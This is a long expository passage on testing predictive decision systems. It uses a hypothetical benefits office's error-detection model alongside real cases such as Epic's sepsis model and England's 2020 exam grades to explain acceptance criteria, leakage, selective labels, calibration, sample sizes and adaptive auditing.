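The office has an easier task, because any error is already in the application when it arrives and a caseworker can look for it. Even so, the office should check that the task is possible before paying for a full system. It can fit a quick model to past applications that caseworkers have examined and see whether the model finds clearly more errors than random selection would. It should also check that people agree on what counts as a serious error. The International Actuarial Association suggests having several people label the same cases independently. If two experienced caseworkers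 disagree about 50 of the same 200 applications, the office needs a clearer definition before it can measure recall.

### The objection to predictive decisions

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, argue that predictive optimization is illegitimate by default and that developers must show how their systems avoid seven recurring flaws. The term covers systems that make decisions about people by using machine learning to predict their future, such as tools that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. They examined eight such applications and found all seven flaws in each.

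One of the flaws Wang and colleagues identify is the gap between predicting an outcome and knowing what to do about it. A model might correctly identify tenants who will be evicted without our knowing whether advice, money or a call to the landlord would help them. Similarly, in the benefits office, a correct flag does not establish that a check before payment is better than a clearer form.

An obvious reply is that without a model, someone still has to choose which 5,000 applications to check, and people predict badly too. Psychologists have compared expert judgement with statistical formulas for more than half a century, and the formulas have usually done at least as well. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) draws on this research. The health-cost case also supports the reply, since researchers could measure the algorithm's bias across millions of patients and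 change its target, whereas changing the habits of thousands of doctors would have been harder.

The reply shows that a model may be better than the alternative, but the developer still has to demonstrate that it is. Wang and colleagues are therefore right about the burden of proof, even if their general conclusion is too strong. Their argument also applies less fully to the office's model, which checks for an existing error and does not predict how anyone's life will go.

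### What to compare the system with

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025) advises agencies to decide explicitly whether AI is a stronger solution than the alternatives before they build or buy it. For the benefits office, the alternatives are its present procedure, a simple rule and random selection. The AI system and each alternative must have the same number of checks, 5,000, or the comparison will favor whichever option checks the most people.

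Suppose caseworkers now use their experience to choose which applications to check, and find 600 serious errors a year. If they instead followed a simple rule of checking applicants who report irregular earnings, they would find 800.

| Way of choosing 5,000 applications | Serious errors found | Serious errors missed | Sound applications checked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random selection | 200 | 1,800 | 4,800 |
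| Present procedure | 600 | 1,400 | 4,400 |
| Simple rule | 800 | 1,200 | 4,200 |
| Model | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |

The model finds only a quarter more than the simple rule, which costs almost nothing to run and which anyone can read. The office should base its decision on that gain, even though a supplier could truthfully advertise the model as five times as good as random selection.

The tester can run two versions of a system on the same past applications, a method that the agency's *Statement 30* calls back-to-back testing. To compare a model with the caseworkers, the office also needs a random sample of the applications they passed.

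### What each kind of error costs

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 12* requires agencies to work out the possible harm from each kind of wrong output and to document the trade-offs. It also warns that relying on a single measure can create false confidence.

Suppose a missed serious error costs the office and the applicant £1,200 on average, after deducting the cost of the check that would have caught it. An unnecessary check costs £150, made up of £60 in staff time and £90 for the applicant's delay and worry. The total cost of errors is then

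cost = £1,200 × missed errors + £150 × unnecessary checks.

This comes to £1.8 million a year for the model, £2.07 million for the simple rule, £2.34 million for the present procedure and £2.88 million for random selection. Random selection is worse than checking nobody, which would cost £2.4 million.

On the same figures, a check is worthwhile when £1,200 × *p* is greater than £150 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that an application contains a serious error. The threshold is therefore 11%, and only applications above it are worth checking. Flagging 10,000 applications instead of 5,000 would find another 400 errors, as in the earlier example. Only 8% of the extra flags would be correct, so total costs would rise to £2.01 million.

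If the office counted only its own staff time, an unnecessary check would cost £60 and the break-even probability would fall below 5%. Doubling the number of flags would then appear to save money. The £90 is a judgement about how much an applicant's time and worry matter, and leaving it out values them at zero. The office should try several values and record which ones would change its decision.

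### Conditions, attackers and testers

A test result holds only for the conditions the tester covered. The benefits office might list conditions such as a new application form, a rise in unemployment that changes who applies, a week without employment records, and use in a neighbouring office. It should also list the uses it rules out. The International Actuarial Association recommends testing cases at the boundaries, where the model may have learned from few examples, and says these tests should reveal the model's limits.

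Which tests are worth running depends partly on who might attack the system. An applicant might guess which answers avoid a flag. An organised group could learn far more by submitting many false applications and comparing the results. A dishonest caseworker could alter the records used to train the model. The office should write down what each attacker knows and can change.

Developers should not be the only people testing their own system. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 26* requires testers to have some independence from developers and test data to be separate from development data. It also tells agencies to design test cases from the requirements before building the system. In small offices without data scientists, InfoGovANZ's *AI Testing Plan Template* (2025) allows risk, records or IT staff to run the tests with outside expertise. Caseworkers should help too, because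 they know which mistakes applicants commonly make.

### Acceptance criteria for the benefits office

An acceptance criterion is a measurable condition, fixed before testing, that the system must meet before release. The office can derive the criterion's limits from the comparisons above.

| Measure | Limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | At least 45%, with 5,000 flags a year | The simple rule reaches 40%, and a model has to beat it clearly to justify its extra cost |
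| False positive rate | At most 10% in every listed group | Random selection would check 10% of sound applications |
| Loss of recall under stress | At most 10 percentage points in each listed condition | A larger fall from 50% would leave the model below the simple rule |
| Delay to a sound application | At most 10 working days | Averages can hide serious harm to one person |
| Stop rule | Suspend the system if it flags over 200 applications in a week, or if anyone loses a payment without a caseworker's decision | Caseworkers can check about 100 a week, and the system has no authority to refuse payments |

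The hypothetical model meets the overall limits with a recall of 50% and a false positive rate of 8.3%. It would fail the stress criterion if a new form cut its recall to 35%.

The limit on false positives applies to each group because an overall average can hide a failure in one of them. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) gives the example of a cancer-detecting device that is 90% accurate overall but performs poorly for a minority. The office has to name its groups in advance, for example by age, disability, first language and type of work, and it needs enough cases in each. In a group with 40 sound applications, one more wrong flag raises the false positive rate by 2.5 percentage points.

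Each criterion should also specify the data, the version of the system and the person who will calculate the result. The agency's introduction to the testing statements, *Evaluate*, limits formal testing to a fixed version and warns that a system that keeps learning can change without anyone updating it. For a system that can give different answers to the same input, *Statement 26* suggests repeating each test case and setting a minimum result across the runs. Where no single answer is correct, as with a summary of an interview, a tester can change the input and check that the output changes or stays the same as expected. For example, rewording an interviewee's answer should not change the facts in the summary.

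A stop rule, which Robodebt lacked, needs a named person with the authority to apply it and a tested way to do so. The agency's *Statement 27* requires agencies to test that people can control the system. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (Boban, 2025), the British government's testing framework, suggests measuring how long a complete shutdown takes. The benefits office should time its own shutdown and confirm that caseworkers can return to the present procedure the same day.

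### Criteria written after the results

If the office decides that a recall of 35% is enough only after seeing that the model reached 38%, the model could not have failed. The 38% figure is still useful, but calling it a pass adds no information.

Reporting only the best of many results is harder to spot. Suppose a model is no better than the simple rule, and each comparison has a 5% chance of making it look better by luck. With 20 independent comparisons across regions, types of benefit and measures of performance, the chance that at least one favours the model is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). A report that presents only the favourable comparison will look convincing to anyone who doesn't know about the other 19.

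Criteria can still change for good reasons. Testers may discover that a measure leaves out underpayments, or that the law has changed. *Statement 12* recommends reviewing the choice of measures as a project develops. The office should record the old criterion, the new one and the reason for the change, then test again on data nobody has examined. Under the Australian standard, agencies should also document any requirement or test they discard and explain why, which makes selective reporting easier to detect.

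### When two criteria conflict

Some combinations of criteria are arithmetically impossible. Suppose 40,000 of the office's applicants are employees and 10,000 are self-employed, and each group has 1,000 applications with serious errors. The model has a recall of 50% and a false positive rate of 8.3% in both groups. It correctly flags 500 applications in each group but wrongly flags 3,250 from employees and 750 from self-employed people, so its precision is 13% for employees and 40% for the self-employed.

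If recall and the false positive rate are equal across groups, precision cannot also be equal unless the model makes no false positives. Precision depends on those two rates and the base rate, and the base rates here are 2.5% and 10%. An office that required all three measures to be equal would reject every realistic model.

Other conflicts depend on how good the model is. Suppose it finds 400 errors among employees and 600 among the self-employed, but wrongly flags 7% of sound applications from employees and 14% from the self-employed. Overall recall is still 50%, but the model breaks the 10% limit for the self-employed. Raising their threshold might reduce wrong flags from 1,270 to 900 but also lose 150 correct ones, lowering overall recall to 42.5%. That frees 520 checks for employees. If one in 20 of those finds an error, recall rises only to 43.8%, still short of 45%.

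The office can improve the model, restrict it to employees or keep its present procedure. It could also accept a lower recall, but the accountable manager should record this as an exception. Ranking the criteria beforehand makes the choice less vulnerable to pressure. Here the group limit should come first. A recall of 43.8% is still better than the office achieves now, while breaking the group limit would subject honest self-employed applicants to more checks than a lottery would. The alternatives need to meet the same limit, because a rule that selects people with irregular earnings would probably lead to even more checks on the self-employed.

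### Three published procedures

British officials, the Australian government and the International Actuarial Association published procedures for this kind of testing in 2025. All three say testers should set objectives early and look beyond average accuracy, and they differ mainly in what they make compulsory.

| | UK framework | Australian standard | International Actuarial Association |
|---|---|---|---|
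| Status | Shared baseline that departments may adapt | Required and recommended criteria | Educational paper without requirements |
| Tests under stress | Depth depends on risk | Required | Suggested, with depth according to risk |
| Tests against attackers | Depth depends on risk | Recommended | Suggested, with specialist help |
| Release | Formal recommendation to proceed, proceed with conditions or rework | Decision based on formal tests of a fixed version | Left to each organisation |

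The Cross-Government Testing Community published a beta version of its UK framework in June 2025, according to CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (2025). Teams record target values at the planning stage, such as the required precision and recall, and later report results against them in a scorecard. They choose from nine groups of tests according to the type of system and its risk. If a difference between groups of people remains after teams try to correct it, Boban wants someone to consciously sign it off and give reasons. This gives the benefits office a way to handle conflicting criteria, although a determined manager could also use it to approve a bad system.

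In one of the framework's sample scorecards, a system passes if it meets a 90% accuracy target. This is only an illustration, but the target would be almost worthless if a team copied it for a rare problem, because a model that never flagged anything would also pass.

Australia's standard is more specific about difficult conditions. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 28* requires several kinds of test:

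- Negative testing means entering incorrect or harmful inputs, such as a birth date in the future.
- Fault injection means breaking part of the system on purpose. The benefits office could cut off its employment records and see whether the model flags everyone, flags nobody or alerts staff.
- Stress testing means running the system for an extended period, with rare cases and under extreme conditions.

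*Statement 28* only recommends adversarial testing, in which testers try to defeat the system as an attacker would, so an agency could satisfy every requirement without finding out whether applicants can avoid a flag by rounding their income. The office should make that test compulsory for a system that looks for fraud or error. An agency must satisfy the requirements to meet the standard, but GovTech Review's *DTA releases new AI technical standard* reports that agencies are "encouraged" to apply it.

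The International Actuarial Association states that its paper imposes no obligations. Its most useful advice is about how much testing is enough. A model that informs an underwriter's decision about whether to insure someone will probably need a different standard of testing from one that makes the decision alone. The association also suggests measuring how far performance declines under stress and setting acceptable error rates across groups, which correspond to two of the benefits office's criteria. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, a technical specification published in November 2025, also matches tests to risks over a system's life.

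None of the three procedures sets a minimum recall or a maximum false positive rate for a benefits office. A general document could hardly do so, because the right limits depend on the base rate, the number of caseworkers and the harm each kind of error causes. The office has to set these limits itself, and a reviewer should ask for the calculation behind each one.

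## Measuring errors on data like the data of real use

The benefits office requires its model to find at least 45% of serious errors while flagging 5,000 applications a year. To check this, a tester runs the model on past applications, compares its flags with the errors those applications contained, and counts the model's mistakes. The result depends on which applications the tester picks, what information the model had when it scored them, and how the office found out whether each one contained a serious error.

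### Four kinds of test data

Developers test a model on cases it was not trained on, because a flexible model can memorise its training cases and score them almost perfectly. The easiest method is a random hold-out, in which the developer trains the model on a random four-fifths of past applications and tests it on the rest. This exposes memorising. But both parts come from the same office, years and form, so the test can't show how well the model works when any of these changes. The test will also understate the model's errors if a household applied twice and one application landed in each part, so the developer should keep each household's applications in the same part.

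A harder test uses data from a later period than the training data. The developer trains the model on loan applications from 2022 to 2024 and tests it on those from 2025. This shows whether the model still works after a year of changes in applicants and rules. The International Actuarial Association lists this "out-of-time" split alongside the ordinary one. The newest cases may not be usable yet, because a loan granted last month has had no time to default. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) point out in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that true outcomes can arrive late or not at all.

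Testing at another site exposes dependence on local habits. Caseworkers in one office might type "see notes" in the income field whenever they have doubts, and a model could learn to rely on that phrase, a signal it would lose in an office without the habit. In tests at another site, the developers have usually still defined the outcome and cleaned the data themselves. External validation, at a place that played no part in building the model, can show that those choices were wrong, especially if local staff reassess the outcomes.

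The benefits office's model might produce these results when it flags a tenth of applications:

| Test data | Recall | Fault that this test adds to the search |
|---|---:|---|
| Random hold-out | 58% | Memorised cases |
| Later year, same office | 50% | Dependence on past conditions |
| Neighbouring office, developer's definitions | 44% | Dependence on local habits |
| External validation, outcomes judged afresh | 38% | Faulty definitions or data preparation |

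The office should use the 50% figure for its own decision, while a neighbouring office that wants to buy the model needs a test on its own applications. All four tests use conditions that have already occurred somewhere, so stress tests have to cover conditions that have not.

The mix of cases in the test data also matters. The International Actuarial Association mentions over-sampling, which means adding extra examples of a rare class. This helps a tester study rare cases, but precision measured directly on that data won't reflect precision in real use. If half the test applications contained a serious error, the office's model would have a precision of 86% on the test, compared with 20% in real use, even with the same recall and false positive rate.

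### The Epic sepsis model in 2021

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital record software, released a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of developing sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

Epic reported its sepsis model's performance as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUROC of 1. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's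 health system.

| | Epic's test | Michigan's test |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Which patients had sepsis | Those billed for it | Those who met surveillance criteria, or had diagnosis codes backed by clinical signs |
| When sepsis began | When a clinician intervened | When the patient met the criteria |

Wong, Otles and colleagues counted 2,552 stays with sepsis. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of those with sepsis. Its recall was 33%, its precision 12% and its false positive rate 17%. Only 183 of the patients it caught had not received timely antibiotics, so it added little to what doctors were already doing.

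Chance can't explain the gap between the two tests, because the 95% interval around Michigan's AUROC ran only from 0.62 to 0.64. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap to how sepsis was defined. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he says Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that billing practices vary between hospitals and that Epic had in effect predicted which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise, and when. Epic replied that the model still helped clinicians to intervene early and that hospital administrators could see its full formula, according to MedCity News (2021). Singh's point is stronger for a hospital, which wants warnings about patients whose sepsis nobody has noticed.

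The Epic sepsis model also performed poorly outside Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of the model and found an average AUROC of 0.65. One of those studies covered nine hospitals, where the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. But Patel and colleagues found that Epic's model for predicting when patients will deteriorate did almost as well in external tests as at Epic's own sites, with AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.80 respectively.

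### Leakage

Leakage occurs when a model is tested with information it would not have in time for the real decision. The first Epic model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the doctor learns little from a high score after that point.

Researchers measured how well a sepsis model ranked about 77,000 patients while varying which of its scores they counted, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). With scores from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked patients with sepsis above other patients 87% of the time. This fell to 62% with only the scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, barely better than chance, with only those from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

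The benefits office could make the same mistake with a field called "further documents requested", which caseworkers fill in only after they suspect an error. A test on completed files might show a recall of 80%, while recall on the files as they arrived would be 50%.

Several checks can find leakage:

- For every input, write down who records it and when, and compare that with the moment of decision.
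- Rebuild each test file as it stood at that moment. If the database overwrites old values, take them from backups or change logs.
- Remove the most influential inputs one at a time. If recall collapses without a single field, find out how staff fill it in.
- Move the cut-off time earlier, as the Michigan researchers did, and see how quickly performance falls.

Once testers find a leaking input, the developer has to remove it or restrict it to values recorded before the decision, and then retrain the model. If testers only blanked the field in the test data, they would be measuring a model that was trained to use it. A shadow run is a further check, because a live system can't receive information from the future.

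### What later versions and studies show

Epic released a second version in 2022, which uses a different type of model and lets each hospital adjust it to local records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits in four American health systems. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, close to or above Epic's own range of 0.83 to 0.86. The first version scored 0.65 to 0.84 on the same visits. When the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the new version's AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90.

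The sites still differed widely. The researchers set the threshold at each one so that recall was 60%:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Base rate | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold needed | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False positive rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

MetroHealth had the best AUROC but a lower precision than Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. AUROC does not depend on the base rate or the threshold, so a hospital can't use it to work out how many false alarms its staff will have to handle. A hospital also can't copy a threshold from elsewhere. Emory's threshold of 37, for example, would catch fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan. The test also excluded between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases at each site, because those patients fell ill within the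 first hour and had no blood count for the model to use. To work out how many of all its sepsis cases the model will catch, a hospital has to count these excluded cases as missed.

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) trained the second version on visits from early 2023 and ran it silently on 198,494 visits in 2024. The AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three recognised definitions of sepsis they used. Easy cases raised these figures, because about two-thirds of the patients went home from the emergency department and few of them had sepsis. Among patients admitted to the hospital from the emergency department, the AUROC of 0.89 fell to 0.75. The benefits office should likewise check whether its model does more than separate simple applications from complicated ones.

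Testers can also let the outcome influence which scores they count. The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of analysing the same 31,951 hospital stays. The usual method takes the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began for patients who developed it, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. That gave an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. But staff can't know in advance which eight hours will precede sepsis. When the researchers instead judged the scores hour by hour, as staff would see them, the AUROC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. They tested the version of the model without local adjustment, and the hourly results depend on how far ahead the analysis looks, so the 0.62 isn't definitive either.

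A sepsis alert may come before the patient meets the formal criteria but after clinicians would have started treatment. In the four health systems, the typical warning came between 1.9 and 10.3 hours before the patient met the criteria. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read about eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7 hours before the patient met the criteria, so an alert two hours before that point would arrive five hours after they wanted to act.

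### Outcomes known only for some people

Another weakness of the sepsis studies is that Wong, Currey and colleagues counted patients as having sepsis only if staff eventually ordered cultures and antibiotics. If the model correctly flagged a patient whom nobody treated, the test would record a false alarm. This is a case of selective labels, where an institution knows the outcome only for people it chose to examine, treat or accept.

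Selective labels can distort several measures at once. Under its present procedure, the benefits office found 600 serious errors last year and missed 1,400. A tester who treats every unchecked application as sound will wrongly count those 1,400 as sound. Suppose the new model flags 1,000 of the 2,000 real errors, including 450 that caseworkers had found. The tester will count the other 550 as false alarms and calculate that the model catches 75% of errors (450 of 600), when it actually catches 50%.

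| | Apparent result | True result |
|---|---:|---:|
| Errors that the model catches | 450 of 600 | 1,000 of 2,000 |
| Recall | 75% | 50% |
| Precision | 9% | 20% |

Recall looks too high because the model and the caseworkers both find obvious errors. Precision looks too low because the 550 errors that only the model found count as false positives. Testing only on applications that caseworkers checked would not solve the problem, since 12% of those contained errors, compared with 4% of all applications.

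The usual remedy is again to check a random sample of the unchecked cases. If caseworkers examine 900 of the 45,000 applications that the model leaves unflagged and find 20 serious errors, the office can estimate that about 1,000 remain among all 45,000. Caseworkers should not know which applications come from the random sample, or they may check those less carefully. If the office checks some kinds of application more often than others, it must weight the results. If it checked one application in 20 in some group, each error found there counts as 20.

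A lender can't observe whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid. If it accepted 6,000 of 10,000 applicants and 300 of them defaulted, the default rate among all applicants could be anywhere from 3% to 43%, depending on how many of the other 4,000 would have defaulted. The lender can narrow that range by accepting a small random share of applicants it would otherwise refuse, at some cost. It can also use records from a period when it accepted more people, or compare strict and lenient loan officers if it assigned applicants to them at random. Any formula that fills in the missing outcomes without such evidence relies on an assumption that the test report should state.

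### England's 2020 exam grades

Sometimes the test data lack one of the system's inputs. In 2020 the British government cancelled England's school exams because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked teachers to predict each student's grade in each subject and to rank the students from strongest to weakest. For most classes taking A levels, the exams that largely decide university places, Ofqual's model did not use the predicted grades. It used the school's past results and its students' earlier attainment to calculate how many of each grade the school should receive, then awarded those grades in the order of the teachers' ranking. In small classes, the predicted grades counted partly or fully.

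In an interim report that August, Ofqual described how it had compared several candidate models. It used each one to predict the 2019 grades from earlier years' data, then measured how often the prediction matched the grade a student had received and how often it came within one grade. Testing on a later year was sensible, but teachers had not ranked the 2019 students, so Ofqual ranked them by their actual exam marks.

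The test therefore showed how well the model performed with a perfect ranking. It could not measure mistakes in the teachers' rankings, on which the real grades would depend. It was also a form of leakage, because it used exam marks, which did not exist in 2020.

Suppose the model correctly predicts that a class of ten will get two As, three Bs, three Cs and two Ds. If the students are ranked by their exam marks, all ten get the right grade. If a teacher's ranking swaps only the second and third students, the fifth and sixth, and the eighth and ninth, six of the ten get the wrong grade, but accuracy to within one grade is still 100%.

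When the A level results came out, nearly 40% of grades were lower than teachers had predicted. Within days, after student protests, the authorities let students take their teachers' grade wherever it was higher. Ranking errors were only part of the controversy, as many people also objected that a school's past results limited what a strong student could achieve. A tester who has to replace a real input can at least add plausible errors to the substitute and report how far accuracy falls. The benefits office would need to do this if it tested on employment records that staff had since corrected, but the live system will receive uncorrected ones.

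### Calibration

A model is calibrated if the probabilities it assigns match how often serious errors occur. For example, about 20% of the applications to which it gives a 20% chance of a serious error should contain one. A model can rank cases well without being calibrated. If every score doubled, the order would stay the same, and so would AUROC and the recall and precision for the 5,000 highest-scoring applications.

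Calibration matters when someone reads the score as a probability. The office calculates that a check is worthwhile only if the chance of an error is above 11%. Suppose the model gives 1,000 applications a score of 12%, but only 60 of them contain errors. Checking them all would prevent £72,000 of harm but cost £141,000 in staff time and delays for applicants whose applications have no errors.

To test calibration, the tester sorts cases into about ten groups by score and compares each group's average score with its actual share of errors. If scores are consistently too high or too low, the developer can fit a correction on one set of recent cases and test it on another. Epic's sepsis scores run from 0 to 100 and look like percentages, but Dutta and colleagues warn that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. Even after rescaling the scores, they measured a calibration error of at least 0.05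 under every definition of sepsis, which is large given that at most 2.9% of visits involve sepsis.

### How many cases a test needs

Every measured rate comes from a limited sample, so a tester should report an interval around it. For rates such as recall, the Wilson interval works well even with few cases:

interval = [*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the measured rate, *n* is the number of cases used to measure it, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Over many samples, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate.

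If the benefits office has a test set with 200 serious errors and the model catches 100, recall is 50% with an interval of about 43% to 57%. The office's minimum is 45%, so it can't conclude from this test that the model meets it. With the same 50% result, the office would need about 380 serious errors to raise the lower end to 45%. Because only 4% of applications contain a serious error, it would have to examine about 9,500 randomly chosen applications, which would take its caseworkers nearly two years.

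An office can save effort by sampling flagged and unflagged applications separately. If caseworkers have already checked all 5,000 flagged applications and found 1,000 errors, the random sample of 900 unflagged ones puts the number of errors missed between about 650 and 1,530. Recall is then between 39% and 61%. A sample of 3,600 would narrow this to about 45% to 55%, but would take caseworkers 36 weeks. An office that can't spare that time should openly acknowledge that it is releasing the model on weaker evidence, or choose a model that beats the minimum by a wider margin.

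Recall is even harder to estimate for small groups. If the test set contains only 20 serious errors from self-employed applicants and the model catches 10, the confidence interval for recall is about 30% to 70%, so the office can't tell whether the model catches a third of such errors or two-thirds. It should collect more cases from that group instead of reporting that the model's recall there equals the average.

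If *n* independent tests all pass, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate at about 3/*n*. This bound is the failure rate *p* at which the chance of all *n* tests passing, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, is 5%. After 300 tests with no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%.

The office requires that nobody lose a payment without a caseworker's decision. Even if 300 tests found no such loss, there could still be 500 a year among 50,000 applications. To support a limit of one in 100,000, the office would need 300,000 tests without a loss, which is six years of applications. The tests must also be independent and resemble real use, so 300 slight variations on one application do not count as 300 tests. The office would do better to prevent such rare failures by design, for example by making the payment software reject any refusal that lacks a caseworker's authorisation,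 and then to inspect and test that check directly.

None of these intervals corrects for leakage or selective labels. With more data, a biased test only becomes more precise about the wrong number.

### When earlier results guide the next test

The formulas above hold only if the tester fixes the sample in advance, which experienced testers rarely do. A tester who sees two wrong flags on self-employed applicants will look at more such applicants, and may stop once the pattern seems clear. This finds faults efficiently but invalidates an ordinary significance test. Checking the result ten times at even intervals and stopping at the first "significant" one raises the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 19%, and with unlimited checks a false alarm is eventually certain.

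One solution is to search freely for weaknesses in one set of data and then test any suspected weakness on a second, unused set, but this requires more cases. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that lets the tester search and draw conclusions from the same cases. It defines a failure as a group that makes up at least a chosen share of cases (5% in the paper's experiments) and on which the system performs below a set minimum.

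The method works like a series of bets. The tester starts with an imaginary £1 and bets against the claim that no group fails. Before each test, the tester uses earlier results to choose a group, then draws a random case from it. The tester's money grows when the system gets the case wrong and shrinks when the system gets it right. The odds are set so that, if the claim is true, the tester can't expect to make money with any strategy.

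For the benefits office, the claim might be that the model wrongly flags at most 10% of sound applications in every large group. The tester bets that the true rate in some group is 30%. Each wrong flag multiplies the stake by 0.3/0.1, or 3, and each correct pass multiplies it by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. The bet is fair if exactly 10% of sound applications are wrongly flagged, because the average multiplier is then 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.78, or 1. A £1 stake becomes £21.60 if 6 of 20 sound applications from self-employed people were wrongly flagged, and about 10p if only 2 were.

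The tester may declare a failure once the stake reaches £20. If no group fails, the chance of the stake ever reaching £20 is at most 5%, however the tester chose the groups and whenever the tester stopped. This is because a series of fair or unfavourable bets has at most a one-in-20 chance of multiplying money twentyfold. More refined versions estimate the best odds as the test proceeds, or spread the stake over several possible starting points, since a tester may need some time to find a weak group.

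Zhou and colleagues tried the method on a language model system that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as their housing, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement in individual categories ranged from 58% to 100%. An automated tester that was not given the categories learned to concentrate on the weak ones. In simulations, a tester who already knew where the fault was could establish it with about 15 to 25 cases.

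Passing such an audit is much weaker evidence than failing it. The method declares a pass by rejecting a second claim, that the tester's strategy will settle on a failing group within a fixed search budget. Zhou and colleagues proved that no valid test can reject this claim with useful power before the budget runs out. A rejection shows that this search did not succeed. It supports a general claim of robustness only if the tester would eventually find any failing group that exists, and even then only as the budget grows without limit. In the simulations, testers with weak search strategies often passed systems that had a real fault.

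With a minimum group size of 5%, the office's audit would offer no assurance about any group of fewer than 2,500 applicants. If the tester invents cases instead of drawing them from real applications, any weakness found may belong to a group smaller than that minimum, and a pass applies only to the kinds of case the tester thought of. The method also does not estimate recall or average performance, because the tester seeks out difficult cases. The office therefore still needs a random sample to measure its error rates, and can use the adaptive audit to look for groups with problems that don't show up in those rates.

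## Testing whether decisions hold when data or modelling choices change

The benefits office has tested its model on last year's applications and found a recall of 50%. Next year's applications will be different, and the developers could have built another model that did equally well on last year's. To find out how much these differences matter, a tester changes the data, then the model, and counts the decisions that change or go wrong.

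### Three kinds of change in the data

Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, distinguish three main kinds of distribution shift:

- Covariate shift is a change in who applies. For example, a factory closes and many of its former workers claim benefits.
- Prior probability shift is a change in how common true cases are. A clearer form might halve the number of serious errors.
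- Concept drift is a change in how inputs relate to outcomes. If a new law lets claimants earn £50 a week more, an undeclared job paying £40 stops being a serious error, although the application looks the same as before.

The office can work out the effect of a new base rate without running the model. If the base rate falls from 4% to 2% while recall and the false positive rate stay the same, 1,000 of the 50,000 applications contain a serious error. The model finds 500 of them and wrongly flags 4,083 of the 49,000 sound applications, so precision falls from 20% to about 11%. The model still meets the office's limits on recall and false positives. But on the office's figures, finding 500 errors saves £600,000 and the unnecessary checks cost about £612,000, so the office would do slightly better to check nobody. The office's criteria therefore also need a limit on total cost.

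Even this is probably too favourable to the model, because a clearer form would mostly prevent simple mistakes. Those are also the easiest to detect, so recall would fall too.

A tester can simulate a change in who applies by giving some existing cases more weight and others less. In the earlier example with 40,000 employees and 10,000 self-employed applicants, the model finds 400 of 1,000 serious errors among employees and 600 of 1,000 among the self-employed. If the self-employed share of applications halves to 10%, overall recall falls from 50% to 46%, because more of the errors now come from employees, where the model misses more of them. If the share falls below about 8%, recall drops under the office's minimum of 45%. Finding this threshold is often more useful than testing a single scenario, because managers can judge how likely the share is to fall that far.

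Reweighting assumes that the model's error rates within each group stay the same. It also can't represent people who never appear in the old data. If 20 old cases have to stand for thousands of new ones, the result depends mostly on chance.

Concept drift is harder to test because old outcomes reflect old rules. If the office knows the law will change, caseworkers can reassess a sample of past applications under the new law, and the tester can compare the model's flags with the new judgements.

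### Stress tests

*Generative Models for Decision-Making under Distributional Shift* (Cheng, Zhu and Xie, 2026) distinguishes the conditions that past data describe from those an institution will face when it acts on its decision. Planners sometimes need scenarios that are worse than usual but still plausible, and past crises are an obvious source.

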